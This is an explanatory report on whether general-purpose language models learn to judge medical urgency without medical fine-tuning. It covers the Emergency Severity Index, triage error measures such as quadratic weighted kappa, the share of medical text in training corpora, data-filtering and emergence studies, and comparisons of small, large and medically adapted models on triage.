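# Whether general-purpose language models learn to recognise medical emergencies without medical fine-tuning

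## What recognising an emergency means for a clinician and for a language model

A large language model is a computer program that learns to predict text from a very large body of writing, most of it unrelated to medicine. It can answer questions on almost any subject. Some of those questions describe an illness, and occasionally the illness is an emergency, meaning a condition in which delay threatens life, a limb, sight or an organ. Tests on hospital records suggest that general-purpose models (models trained on broad text, which the user has not adapted to medicine) can often tell a dangerous presentation from a harmless one. How much those tests prove depends on what "recognising an emergency" means, and the way hospital nurses sort patients provides a working definition.

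### How nurses grade urgency

Triage is the sorting of patients by how urgently they need care. The Emergency Severity Index (ESI) is a five-level triage scale on which 1 is the most urgent and 5 the least. Emergency physicians Richard Wuerz and David Eitel devised it in 1998. The current rules are in the Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023), which reports that 94% of US emergency departments use the scale. To assign a level, a nurse works through four decision points, A to D, in order.

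At decision point A, the clinician judges whether the patient needs a life-saving intervention at once, such as help with breathing, an emergency drug, an electric shock to the heart or a large volume of fluid. If so, the patient is level 1 and the grading ends. Diagnostic tests do not count because they are not treatments, so needing an urgent brain scan for a suspected stroke does not make a patient level 1.

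At decision point B, the nurse judges whether the situation is high-risk. A patient qualifies for level 2 if they have a condition that could soon get worse or needs time-sensitive treatment, new confusion or drowsiness, or severe pain or distress. Examples include chest pain that suggests a heart attack and fever in someone on chemotherapy. A pain score of 7 out of 10 is a reason to consider level 2, but it doesn't qualify a patient by itself. A patient with a painful broken bone and good blood flow beyond the break can wait with ice and painkillers, while a patient in pain from a sickle cell crisis cannot. This judgement is hard even for professionals, and research cited by the Emergency Nurses Association put nurses' accuracy at this decision point at about 43%.

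At decision point C, the nurse predicts how many types of resource the patient will use before a doctor can decide where the patient goes next. Blood and urine tests together count as one resource, a blood test and a chest X-ray count as two, and tablets, crutches and repeat prescriptions don't count. No resources means level 5, one means level 4, and two or more mean level 3.

Decision point D is a check for patients who are sicker than they look. If an adult has a heart rate above 100 beats a minute, a breathing rate above 20 or a blood oxygen level below 92%, the nurse reconsiders the triage level and often raises the patient to level 2. But one of the handbook's worked cases stays at level 3 with a heart rate of 102, because every other reading is normal.

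Three invented patients show how the steps run.

- A woman of 35 arrives twenty minutes after a wasp sting with swollen lips, a wheeze and a blood pressure of 78/40. She needs an injection of epinephrine (adrenaline) immediately, so decision point A puts her at level 1. She may well go home the same day, which has no bearing on the grade.
- A man of 66 with no history of lung disease has had a cough for five days. He is alert and talks in full sentences, and neither A nor B catches him. He will need blood tests and a chest X-ray, which makes him a provisional level 3. Then the nurse measures a breathing rate of 26, a heart rate of 108 and an oxygen level of 90%, and decision point D moves him up to level 2.
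- A woman of 24 has turned her ankle. It is swollen and moderately painful, her foot is warm, and her vital signs are normal. She needs one X-ray. The splint and the painkillers do not count, so she is level 4.

### What an ESI level measures

If the woman with the ankle had also cut her shin and needed stitches, she would move up to level 3, because stitching counts as a second resource, although she would be in no more danger. In a similar case from the handbook, a healthy 19-year-old with a sore throat is level 4 in a department that routinely takes throat cultures and level 5 in one that does not.

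Levels 1 and 2 therefore depend mainly on how much danger the patient is in, and levels 3 to 5 largely on the tests and treatments the patient is expected to need. Level 2 also includes patients in severe pain, and health workers who have pricked themselves with a used needle and need preventive drugs soon. Most patients fall in levels 3 to 5. *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2023) examined 5.3 million adult visits to 21 Californian emergency departments. Nurses had put 61.4% of them at level 3 and about 82% at levels 3 to 5.

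So agreement with ESI only partly shows that a model recognises severity. A model that confuses level 4 with level 5 has misjudged how many tests a department will order, but one that puts a level-2 patient at level 3 has probably missed an emergency. *Use of a Large Language Model to Assess Clinical Acuity of Adults* (Williams, Zack and colleagues, 2024) lists among its limitations that ESI combines how ill patients are with what they will need, and the two do not always go together.

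Researchers also simplify the rules when they write them out for a model, which can change the answer. Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, gave six models a version that checks vital signs only for patients expected to need two or more resources. The handbook has nurses check them for everyone not already at level 1 or 2. A patient expected to need one resource who has a heart rate of 130 would be placed at level 4 under the researchers' version, while a nurse might well choose level 2.

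### Four abilities under one name

"Recognising emergencies" can refer to any of four abilities in a model. One of the handbook's cases helps distinguish them. A 28-year-old woman whose last period was eight weeks ago has abdominal pain, a heart rate of 120 and a blood pressure of 92/50. She may be bleeding from a ruptured ectopic pregnancy (a pregnancy outside the womb).

Knowing that a condition is dangerous is general knowledge. A student can learn from a book that a ruptured ectopic pregnancy can kill, and a model has the same knowledge, in practical terms, if it answers correctly when the question names the condition. Spotting the condition in a particular patient is harder, because the reader has to infer it from the pain, the missed period and the fast pulse. Assigning a triage level also requires knowing the rules of the scale. Under ESI, this patient is a level 3 based on the resources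 she is expected to need, but a level 2 once her vital signs are considered. The right action depends on where she is. In a hospital she needs a bed and a doctor straight away, and at home she needs an ambulance. Her ESI level does not specify these actions and, unlike the Australasian, Canadian and Manchester triage scales, ESI does not set a time within which a doctor should see her.

A model can identify warning signs and still misjudge how urgent a case is. Srirag and colleagues had two general-purpose models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, pick out warning signs from the later part of simulated conversations between nurses and patients. The two models agreed on an average of 3.8 warning signs per patient at level 1, the most urgent, and 1.8 at level 5, the least urgent, so the count did track severity. Yet all six models in the study, including these two, tended to grade level-1 patients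 as less urgent than they were. The count is weak evidence because it records agreement between two models rather than a clinician's judgment, and the average of nearly two warning signs per level-5 patient suggests that the models may have flagged signs generously. Still, the models plainly found relevant information that their urgency grades did not reflect.

An emergency can also be graded correctly without being recognised. A crude rule that assigns every patient with chest pain to level 2 would grade many heart attacks correctly without using any other information about the patient.

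### How a model is trained, and what "without medical fine-tuning" leaves out

Doctors and nurses acquire these abilities from teaching and from patients. Whatever a language model has of them comes from text, in stages.

Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage. Given a stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to every word or part of a word that could come next. Training then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next piece more probable, and repeats this an enormous number of times. No one labels any patient as urgent, but after a passage about crushing chest pain that spreads to the left arm, the text is more likely to describe someone calling an ambulance than going to bed early. A model that predicts such passages well has learned some link between the symptoms and their consequences.

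In post-training, the developer teaches the pretrained model to follow instructions and to answer in ways that people prefer. Developers disclose little about this stage. Williams and colleagues, who tested the March 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, describe both as general-purpose models without specific medical fine-tuning, but also note that few details of their training are public. The developer's examples may have included medical questions, so "without medical fine-tuning" means only that the user did not fine-tune the model on medical material.

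Medical fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on medical text or medical tasks. *From Triage to Discharge* (Srirag, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 46 papers on language technology in emergency care, describes both kinds. Some researchers continue a model's training on hospital notes before they adapt it to a task such as summarising. Others train it directly on patients' complaints and vital signs, labelled with the correct triage level. Because a model trained the second way has been trained to triage, its success is little evidence of what models can learn from broad text alone.

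Zero-shot use means asking a model to do a task from instructions alone, with no worked examples and no extra training. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-4 the histories of two patients at a time and asked which patient was more acutely ill, treating each pair separately. They suggest that this may be easier than assigning a formal ESI level, and argue that it is closer to a decision clinicians face, such as who gets the last resuscitation bed. Zero-shot instructions can also include the rules for a task. The six models that graded conversations were given the ESI rules, so they did not need to have learned the scale from their training text.

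If a model can judge urgency under these conditions, the ability is emergent in the loose sense that nobody trained the model for it directly. Some researchers use "emergent" only for abilities that appear suddenly as models get larger.

### Counting the errors

Under-triage is rating a patient as less urgent than the reference standard does, and over-triage is rating the patient as more urgent. The reference standard, which decides whether an answer is right, may be another clinician's grade or what later happened to the patient. Sax and colleagues used later events, counting a level-3 patient as under-triaged if the patient went on to need a life-saving or similarly critical intervention, and as over-triaged if the patient used fewer than two resources.

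Two further measures apply when the answer is yes or no. Sensitivity is the share of true emergencies that a model flags, and specificity is the share of non-emergencies that it leaves unflagged. If 50 of 1,000 patients have emergencies, a model that flags 40 of those 50 and 190 of the other 950 has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 80%. It misses ten emergencies, and only 40 of the 230 patients it flags (about 17%) have one.

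A model can reach 100% on either measure at the other's expense, for example by flagging every patient so that it misses no emergencies. But over-triage also harms patients. The review *Pediatric emergency triage systems* points out that truly urgent patients wait longer when a department treats too many mild cases as urgent. The under-triage rate also depends heavily on the denominator. In the Californian data, under-triage affected only 3.3% of all visits, but the nurses' sensitivity for patients who needed critical interventions was 65.9%, meaning they placed about a third of these patients at levels 3 to 5. Specificity was 83.4%. These results are for version 4 of the scale, which the 2023 handbook has since replaced.

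For the full five levels, many studies simply report the percentage of exact matches. That treats a level-1 patient graded 2 and a level-1 patient graded 5 as equally wrong, and the survey of 46 papers recommends a weighted measure instead. The usual one is quadratic weighted kappa (QWK):

$$\mathrm{QWK} = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,E_{ij}}, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{(i-j)^2}{(k-1)^2}$$

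Here $k$ is the number of levels, and $O_{ij}$ is the observed share of patients whom the reference puts at level $i$ and the model at level $j$. $E_{ij}$ is the share expected by chance, which is the proportion of patients the reference puts at level $i$ multiplied by the proportion the model puts at level $j$. The weight $w_{ij}$ increases with the size of the disagreement. On a five-level scale, it is 1/16 for an error of one level and 1 for an error of four levels. A QWK of 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance-level agreement, and a negative value is worse than chance.

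Suppose there are ten patients, two at each of the five levels, and a model grades eight correctly but puts both level-2 patients at level 3. The weighted observed disagreement is 0.2 × 1/16 = 0.0125. The weighted chance disagreement, summed over all 25 combinations of levels, is 0.2375. QWK is 1 − 0.0125/0.2375, or about 0.95. The table compares this with two other ways of misgrading two patients.

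| The model's two errors | Exact matches | Level 1–2 patients kept at level 1 or 2 | QWK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both level-2 patients graded 3 | 8 of 10 | 2 of 4 | 0.95 |
| Both level-4 patients graded 3 | 8 of 10 | 4 of 4 | 0.95 |
| Both level-1 patients graded 5 | 8 of 10 | 2 of 4 | 0.20 |

QWK reveals the problem in the last row, which the percentage of exact matches does not show. It cannot distinguish the other two rows, although one model sent two high-risk patients to wait and the other was only cautious about two minor injuries. The formula squares the distance between levels, so an error counts the same whether the model rated the patient as too urgent or not urgent enough.

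Clinicians have long complained about this leniency. Mirhaghi (2015), in *Comment on Alquraini et al.*, objected that weighted kappa gives too little weight to one-level disagreements and so makes triage scales look more reliable than they are. The choice of weights can change kappa substantially. In *Evaluating Implementation of the Emergency Severity Index in a Belgian Hospital*, nurses graded 77.5% of written cases correctly. The same set of answers gave a kappa of 0.72 with no weights, 0.79 with weights designed for triage, and 0.92 with quadratic weights.

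*Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026), a mathematical treatment of such measures, shows that QWK also depends on the mix of patients. Test sets often have roughly equal numbers of patients at each level, while in the Californian departments fewer than 1% of patients were at level 1. A model could therefore get different QWK scores in the two settings even if it graded patients at each level equally well in both.

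## Medical text in general training data and what it can teach

The collections of text that developers call general contain a great deal of medicine, and developers put some of it there on purpose.

### How much medicine a general collection contains

*The Pile* (Gao, Biderman and colleagues, 2021) combines 22 sources into 825 GiB of English text for training general models. PubMed Central, a US government library of full-text biomedical papers, makes up 14.40% of the text in one training pass through the collection, more than any other source except general web pages. Gao and colleagues included it in the hope of helping medical uses, and set it to appear twice in each pass. PubMed abstracts make up another 3.07%. More than a sixth of the text in each pass therefore comes from biomedical publishing, although much of that is laboratory biology with little bearing on recognising medical emergencies.

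Later collections consist mostly of web pages, and medicine is a smaller share of them. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) used a small classifier to sort 200 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of cleaned web text by topic. Health pages, a broad category that includes wellness, nutrition and veterinary pages, made up 6.5%. That share rose to 14.3% after a common filter that keeps pages of educational value, so a developer who only wants better prose can unintentionally double the share of health text. In the web collection described in *FLUX* (2026), health was the largest topic, at 9.53%.

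Essential AI (2025) used a much stricter filter in *Essential-Web v1.0*. The company labelled 23.6 billion web documents, totalling 24 trillion tokens, and selected scientific medical pages that showed some reasoning and were technically correct. These pages contained 433 billion tokens, or 1.8% of the total. Even this subset would take a person nearly 2,500 years to read at 250 words a minute without a break.

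The medical share is similarly small in French text. In *Where Does the Signal Live?* (June 2026), Huang, Sun and colleagues ran a topic classifier over three collections and kept 5.3% of web documents, 7.7% of PDFs and 1.5% of Wikipedia articles as medical.

These collections are all open. Essential AI points out that developers rarely disclose what data they trained their models on, even when they release the models, so the share of medical text in the leading commercial systems' training data is unknown.

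### Which texts link symptoms to urgency

None of these collections labels pages about illness by how dangerous the illness is, so any account of what the text could teach about urgency has to rely on the kinds of pages it contains.

Patient leaflets link symptoms to urgency most directly. A leaflet on head injuries lists signs that call for an ambulance, such as a seizure or repeated vomiting, and then signs that can wait, such as a mild headache. Patient education and lifestyle advice made up 19.9% of the medical web documents that Huang and colleagues sorted. But leaflets tend to be cautious, and they seldom mention how many people with an alarming symptom turn out to be fine.

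Guidelines add thresholds and combinations of findings, such as the heart rate at which a nurse following the ESI handbook should reconsider a patient's triage level. Guidelines made up 3.3% of the French medical web documents but 9.1% of the medical PDFs, so a developer who leaves out PDFs loses a good source of them.

A case report follows one patient from the first complaint to the outcome, which is the closest public text comes to a nurse's experience of seeing how patients turn out. Cases and vignettes made up 2.2% of the French medical web documents. That is roughly 400,000 documents, or a little over one in a thousand of all the French web pages. The count is rough because about a third of the pages the classifier labelled as cases had a different reference label, and it missed more than a third of the pages whose reference label was "case". Doctors also tend to publish unusual cases,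 so a typical heart attack is rarely written up.

Forums, unlike the professional sources, contain patients' descriptions of symptoms in their own words, with irrelevant details left in. The replies range from sound to dangerous, and threads often end before anyone finds out what was wrong with the patient.

Much of the remaining text has little to do with severity. Commercial pages made up 14.5% of the French medical web documents, and pages on wellness, supplements and alternative medicine another 7.4%.

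Real triage notes are probably rare in public text, although no study of these collections has counted them. Hospitals write vast numbers of these notes, but privacy rules prevent most from being published. *Merging Clinical Knowledge into Large Language Models for Medical Research and Applications* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists the usual text sources for pretraining medical models. None consists of triage notes, though some contain other hospital records. One set from the University of Florida's repository has more than 82 billion tokens, over 1,800 times the size of the English doctor–patient conversations on the same list. Another, MIMIC-III, is open to researchers who apply for access, but it covers intensive care patients, few of whom were admitted with minor problems.

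Emergency visits for harmless conditions are written about even less. Nobody writes about a man who goes home with painkillers because his chest pain was a pulled muscle, but he may appear in a medical journal or a court judgment if it was a torn aorta. Chest pain is therefore probably fatal more often in public text than in emergency departments.

### How predicting one sentence could teach severity, or a shortcut

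Consider a sentence of the kind that a parent might write about a child with meningitis: "The spots didn't fade when she pressed a glass against them, so she dialled 999." British leaflets teach parents this test because spots that stay visible under pressure can mean a dangerous blood infection, and 999 is the British emergency number. When pretraining reaches the word "dialled", the model has to predict what follows. The penalty for a poor prediction, called the loss, depends on the probability $p$ that the model gave to the piece of text that really came next:

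$$L = -\ln p$$

The loss is 2.30 if the model gives "999" a probability of 10%, and 0.36 if it gives 70%. The spots and the glass are the only details in the sentence that make an emergency number more likely than a sister's number, so lowering the loss strengthens a link between those words and the call for help.

A model learns very little from one sentence, but the same illness also appears in leaflets, case reports and news stories. These describe it in different words and have different endings, such as an ambulance, an injection of antibiotics or a night in intensive care. A model can predict all of these endings better if it represents what the passages have in common, which is that a child is in danger.

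However, the model can also lower the loss on the original sentence in a simpler way, by linking "999" to any mention of a glass and spots, regardless of whether the spots faded. How much predictive accuracy this loses depends on how often the harmless version of the story, in which the spots fade, appears in the training text.

Suppose the text contains 100 such sentences, and the parent always dials 999 if the spots stay and the family doctor if they fade. (In reality, a rash that fades does not rule out the illness.) One model uses only the mention of the glass and the spots, so it can do no better than give each number a probability equal to its overall frequency. A second model also uses the result of the test and gives the correct number a probability of 99%. The table shows the average loss of each model for two invented mixes of text.

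| Sentences in which the spots stay / fade | Loss of the model that ignores the result | Loss of the model that uses it | Benefit of using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 / 50 | 0.69 | 0.01 | 0.68 |
| 95 / 5 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.19 |

When the text is lopsided, the benefit of reading the result falls to just over a quarter of what it was. If harmless visits are as scarce in public text as they seem to be, training does less to teach a model when a frightening phrase does not signal an emergency, a distinction that triage constantly relies on.

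General training text is still useful, though. A large model has also learned from a great deal of text on other subjects how "didn't" changes the meaning of a sentence, and it may apply that knowledge here. Testing with the original sentence can't show whether a model understands the negation or has only linked the famous phrase to an emergency, because it would advise calling 999 in either case. A tester would have to change the wording, either by describing the dangerous rash without the phrase or by keeping the phrase and saying that the spots faded.

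### Adding medical text and taking it away

If models get their medical ability from medical text, adding more of it to their training data should improve that ability, and removing it should weaken it. Researchers have tested both changes on small models, mostly using exam questions.

Essential AI trained a model with 2.3 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) on 320 billion tokens of general web text. It then finished training the model several times from the same starting point, each time with 80 billion tokens from a different collection. It tested the resulting models on MedQA, a set of questions styled on the US medical licensing exam, and on MMLU-Med, which covers six subjects including anatomy, genetics and professional medicine. Each question has four options, so random guessing would get about 25% right.

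The model whose training ended with general web text scored 25.9% on MedQA, and the one whose training ended with filtered medical text scored 30.1%. Both scores are close to chance. The gap was wider on MMLU-Med, where they scored 31.0% and 39.2%.

Those better scores came from a 205-billion-token selection of the medical pages. Essential AI had put it through a second filter, which favours pages that resemble answers to questions and instructions. The general web text had passed the same filter. The full set of 433 billion tokens gave lower scores of 28.1% on MedQA and 29.5% on MMLU-Med, the latter slightly below general web text. An older medical collection gave 25.3% and 25.7%. All the models were trained on the same number of tokens, so switching to medical pages was not enough by itself, and the style of the pages seems to have mattered. Neither exam measures triage, so a model could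 do well in anatomy and genetics without being able to tell which patient should be seen first.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested whether developers could keep dangerous knowledge out of a model, using medicine as a harmless stand-in. They trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages with the medical content removed. The largest filtered models scored close to chance on MedQA and on MedMCQA, a set of questions from Indian medical entrance exams. Their scores in non-medical subjects barely changed.

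The filtered models also did badly on health questions that people often type into search engines. Another language model graded the answers, and by its grades the most thoroughly filtered models were about ten times less correct than the unfiltered one. One answer linked dry lips to cancer and heart disease, and another called a red eye "a serious condition". Both answers raise alarm over complaints that are usually minor, but they are selected examples, and Rathi and Radford did not score urgency.

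Removing whole medical documents from the training data left the largest model about as good at predicting medical text as a model trained on unfiltered data with one thirtieth of the computation. Removing individual medical words and passages from all documents left it only about as good as one trained on unfiltered data with one seven-thousandth of the computation. This fits the idea that models also learn medicine from passages in pages about other subjects, such as a biography that describes a person's last illness. If so, the share of health pages in a dataset understates how much medical text a model is trained on.

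Glarou and Jaggi (2026) found the same pattern in *DETER* when they removed the most medical fifth of the training text, document by document, for models of up to 1.03 billion parameters. At every size, the average loss on correct answers to medical questions rose by between 1.24 and 1.39, compared with 0.30 to 0.49 for biology questions. For general subjects, it changed by at most 0.10 in either direction. About 100,000 tokens of biomedical papers, roughly the length of a novel, brought the largest filtered model back to the unfiltered model's level at predicting such papers. Some of that recovery may come from relearning the papers' style.

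A search found no experiment that removed medical text from pretraining and then tested judgements of urgency. The claim that medical text teaches general models to judge severity is therefore an inference, though a reasonable one, since a model that can't tell one disease from another has little to base a judgement on. But some of the ability could come from text that no medical filter would catch, such as stories in which people panic or send for help.

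### Textbook text against clinical cases

The type of medical text may matter as much as the amount. Fan, Wang and colleagues tested this in *Didactic knowledge or Clinical Cases?* (September 2026) using the base versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, which have been through pretraining but not post-training. They fine-tuned copies of each model on textbook-style text, clinical cases or mixtures of the two, always with the same number of tokens. The textbook-style text covered definitions, mechanisms and facts about drugs. The cases were exam questions about individual patients and MIMIC-III hospital records cut off at successive stages, so that the model saw only what the staff knew at the time.

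Scores on exam questions were nearly the same after either kind of training. On the later, more clinical parts of MedQA, Qwen scored 57.1% after training on textbook-style text and 57.6% after training on cases. Scores differed clearly on tasks built from hospital records. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on three of these tasks, with the developers' own instruction-following versions for comparison.

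| Model and training | Which hospital service | Main diagnosis | Where the patient went on discharge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, base version | 34 | 72 | 15 |
| Qwen, textbook-style text | 59 | 76 | 26 |
| Qwen, three parts textbook to one part cases | 70 | 83 | 53 |
| Qwen, cases only | 73 | 83 | 52 |
| Qwen, developer's instruction-following version | 50 | 75 | 43 |
| Llama, base version | 68 | 56 | 16 |
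| Llama, textbook-style text | 77 | 55 | 31 |
| Llama, three parts textbook to one part cases | 72 | 73 | 46 |
| Llama, cases only | 81 | 72 | 57 |
| Llama, developer's instruction-following version | 61 | 62 | 44 |

Qwen gained nearly all of the benefit when cases made up one quarter of the training mix. With the same mix, Llama did so only on the main diagnosis, and it was worse at choosing the hospital service than when trained on textbook-style text alone.

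A further test of Qwen suggests why training on cases helps. The version trained on textbook-style text was better at listing the symptoms of a named disease, scoring 64.7 against 57.7 for the version trained on cases. The version trained on cases was better at naming a disease from its typical symptoms, by 35.1 to 30.2, and kept a similar lead when the symptoms were atypical. Emergencies also present as symptoms with no diagnosis, like the possible ectopic pregnancy in the ESI handbook's case.

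These results are weaker evidence about general-purpose models than they look. Fan and colleagues fine-tuned models already trained on a great deal of medical text, so the experiment does not show what models would learn from the same texts during pretraining. Some of the training cases and all of the hospital tasks come from MIMIC-III. Even if no patient appears in both, a model trained on those records could have learned how one hospital names services and plans discharges. The very low discharge scores of the base versions may partly reflect trouble following instructions, because the developers' own versions reached 43% and 44% without this training. Compared with those versions, the gain from cases is 9 points for Qwen and 13 for Llama. None of the tasks measures urgency. Predicting where a patient goes on discharge comes closest, since sicker patients are more likely to need a nursing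 home, but patients who live alone are also more likely to need one.

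## Effects of model size and of further medical training

Larger models learn more from the same text. If models learn to judge urgency from general text, larger models should therefore judge it better, and further medical training may add little. Researchers have tested both predictions, but more often on exam questions than on patients who need triage.

### Gradual gains and sudden jumps

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) uses the stricter definition of an emergent ability, which is one that smaller models lack and larger models have. Accuracy stays close to chance up to some threshold of model size and then rises well above chance, so the rise can't be predicted from the results of small models.

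One of the examples Wei and colleagues give is MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, several of them medical. Models from 2020 to 2022 with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing on average, while those with 70 to 280 billion did much better. Wei and colleagues add that better training data can lower this kind of size threshold. They also looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, but its task on suicide risk had too few examples to show how accuracy changes with size.

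Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, objected that many of these jumps come from how the tasks are scored. Suppose assigning the correct ESI level requires three independent steps: judging the danger, counting the resources and checking the vital signs. If a model gets each step right with probability $p$, it gets the level right with probability $p^3$. The table compares three models of increasing skill on this task and on a ten-step task.

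| Accuracy on each step | All three steps correct | All ten steps correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.11 |
| 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.60 |

Accuracy on each step rises by 0.35 from the weakest model to the strongest, but the score on the three-step task rises by 0.64. On the ten-step task, the weakest model looks incapable and the strongest fairly competent, although the underlying skill did not change suddenly. *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) analyses this effect mathematically. In its experiments, scores jumped on tasks that required several correct fields at once and improved gradually on tasks with a single field.

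Errors compound less than this in real ESI grading. Grading a level-1 patient ends at the first step, decision point A, and in other cases two mistakes sometimes cancel out.

Schaeffer and colleagues showed the effect on arithmetic. GPT-3 models seemed to learn it suddenly when only a fully correct answer counted, and gradually when the score gave credit for each correct part. In their survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) doubt that partial credit measures arithmetic. The sum of 4237 and 5487 is 9724, and a model that answers 2724 loses very little credit, although it is off by 7,000. Partial credit has the same weakness in triage, where QWK barely penalises a model that puts a level-2 patient at level 3.

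Wei and colleagues had already found some support for the objection. On six BIG-Bench tasks, the probability that small models assigned to the correct answers rose steadily with size, while their accuracy stayed near chance. But several of the tasks where performance jumps require only one choice from a list, so errors compounding over several steps can't be the whole explanation.

Later studies have had mixed results. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du and colleagues (2024) tested models at successive points in training. Accuracy on MMLU and on C-Eval, a similar set of questions in Chinese, began to rise only once the pretraining loss had fallen below a certain value. The probability that the models gave to the correct option showed the same turning point, even though that measure gives partial credit. However, Berti and colleagues cite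 Sun and Wang's analysis of two snapshots of a public leaderboard, with 1,186 and 4,569 models, in which none of the twelve benchmarks showed a sharp jump with model size.

The survey credits a third position to Zhao and colleagues, that luck in training makes the curves look sharper or smoother than they are. They trained at least 200 small models at each size on counting and addition, changing only the random starting point. Near the critical size, some runs succeeded and others failed, with few in between, and the share that succeeded rose smoothly with size. Every triage comparison described below has only one model at each size, so any of them could show a jump or a smooth line by chance.

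Medicine may be more prone than the average subject to real jumps in knowledge as models grow, because it makes up a small share of general text. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu and colleagues (2025) mixed invented biographies into a large body of web text. The amount the models learned from the biographies changed abruptly with model size and with the share of biographies in the mix. If facts about a rare emergency follow the same pattern, one model might know almost nothing about it while a somewhat larger one knows a good deal. Invented biographies are an extreme case, though, since a real illness also comes up in texts about other illnesses.

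### Triage accuracy in small and large models

Zhang, Guo and Gong (2026) tested the effect of size most directly, in *Locally Deployable Small Language Models for Emergency Department Decision Support*. They gave eight open models and two commercial ones the history, personal details and first vital signs of emergency patients from MIMIC-IV, a database of hospital records. The instructions described each ESI level in one line, and the level recorded at triage counted as correct. The table shows the percentage of exact matches on about 420 test patients. The last column gives the result after fine-tuning on other patients from the same database, using whichever of three methods worked best for each model.

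| Model | Parameters (billions) | Zero-shot | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 1 | 29.4 | 65.3 |
| Qwen2.5 | 1.5 | 27.5 | 64.3 |
| Llama 3.2 | 3 | 41.6 | 63.5 |
| Qwen2.5 | 3 | 46.9 | 65.5 |
| Qwen3 | 4 | 48.1 | 66.0 |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 | 51.9 | 65.6 |
| Mistral | 7 | 53.6 | 65.7 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 | 53.6 | 62.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | undisclosed | 57.9 | not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | undisclosed | 62.7 | not tested |

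Zero-shot accuracy rises with size in both the Llama and the Qwen2.5 models. The largest gain, 19 points, is between the Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. Nurses had put 46% of these patients at level 2 and 45% at level 3, so a rule that placed everyone at level 2 would score about 46%. The 3- and 4-billion-parameter models did about as well as this rule, and the smallest models did far worse. The 19-point gain therefore does not show that a model begins to understand danger at 3 billion parameters. The smallest models may also have struggled to follow the instructions, which larger models tend to do better whatever the subject.

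Models with 7 billion or more parameters beat the fixed rule by 6 to 17 points, which is better evidence of some real judgement than the smaller models' scores provide. The test had so few patients that chance could move any one score by about 5 points either way.

Zhang and colleagues also used a more lenient score, which accepts a grade one level too urgent but requires an exact match for level-1 patients. Sonnet 4.5 scored highest, at 82.5%. A model that placed every patient at level 2 would score about 91%, so the lenient score can't show that a model is reading the case.

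The results do not show a sudden jump in the strict sense, but they could easily have missed one. The open models differ in size by less than a factor of ten, and none has fewer than 1 billion parameters. Williams and colleagues compared only two generations, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, on their pairs of patients, which is too few to show the shape of a curve. The checkpoint method of Du and colleagues would be a better test. Researchers could have an open model grade the same patients at many points in its training, and track the probability it gives to the correct level as well as its accuracy. Du and colleagues used the method on MMLU and C-Eval, which measure general knowledge, not urgency.

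Larger models also do not always agree more closely with nurses. Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Adapted Small Language Models for Reliable Clinical Triage*, tested several open models on 353 visits to a children's hospital. When the models read a short summary of each case, Qwen2.5 disagreed with the nurse's ESI level in 51.7% of cases at 7 billion parameters and 45.6% at 14 billion. GPT-OSS, a family of open models from OpenAI, disagreed in 56.9% at 20 billion and 52.6% at 120 billion. When the models read the nurse's original notes instead, the larger model in each family did slightly worse than the smaller one.

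The two models made different kinds of error, which the totals don't show. With the summaries, the 120-billion-parameter model rated a level-2 child as level 3 or less urgent in 4.8% of all cases, compared with 12.9% for the 20-billion-parameter model. It also moved less urgent children up to level 1 or 2 far more often (22.7% of cases, compared with 7.0%), so some of its apparent safety came from grading more cautiously.

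### Medical models against the models they came from

If general training left a large gap in what a model knows about medicine, further medical training should clearly improve it.

Jeong, Mani and colleagues (2025), in *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, compared ten medical language models with the general models they were adapted from. They chose the best prompt for each model separately, because a prompt that suits one model can work badly for another. They counted a difference as a win or a loss only if it was too large to be explained by the choice of questions.

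On questions about clinical notes, with three worked examples in the prompt, the medical models did better in 26.7% of comparisons, tied in 16.7% and did worse in 56.7%. There were just 30 comparisons, covering ten models and three datasets. One dataset asks whether a statement follows from a sentence in a patient's notes, and the other two ask what a medical abbreviation means. Without worked examples, the team could add five datasets of longer notes, and the medical models lost less often, winning 28% of comparisons, tying 36% and losing 36%. On exam-style questions, also without examples, they won only 9% and lost 35%.

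Two medical models did much better than the rest. Without examples in the prompt, Med42-v1-70B beat its general counterpart on six of the eight clinical-note datasets and Clinical-Camel-70B on seven, and neither did worse on any. Jeong and colleagues note that these two were trained on more than research articles, and that much of their training material was in the form of conversations. This is consistent with Essential AI's experiments, in which the style of medical pages mattered as well as their subject.

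Medical text may still be useful despite the many ties and losses. The general models may already have learned from the same articles, in which case training on them again adds little. Rathi and Radford's experiment, which removed medical text from pretraining, is better evidence of what that text contributes.

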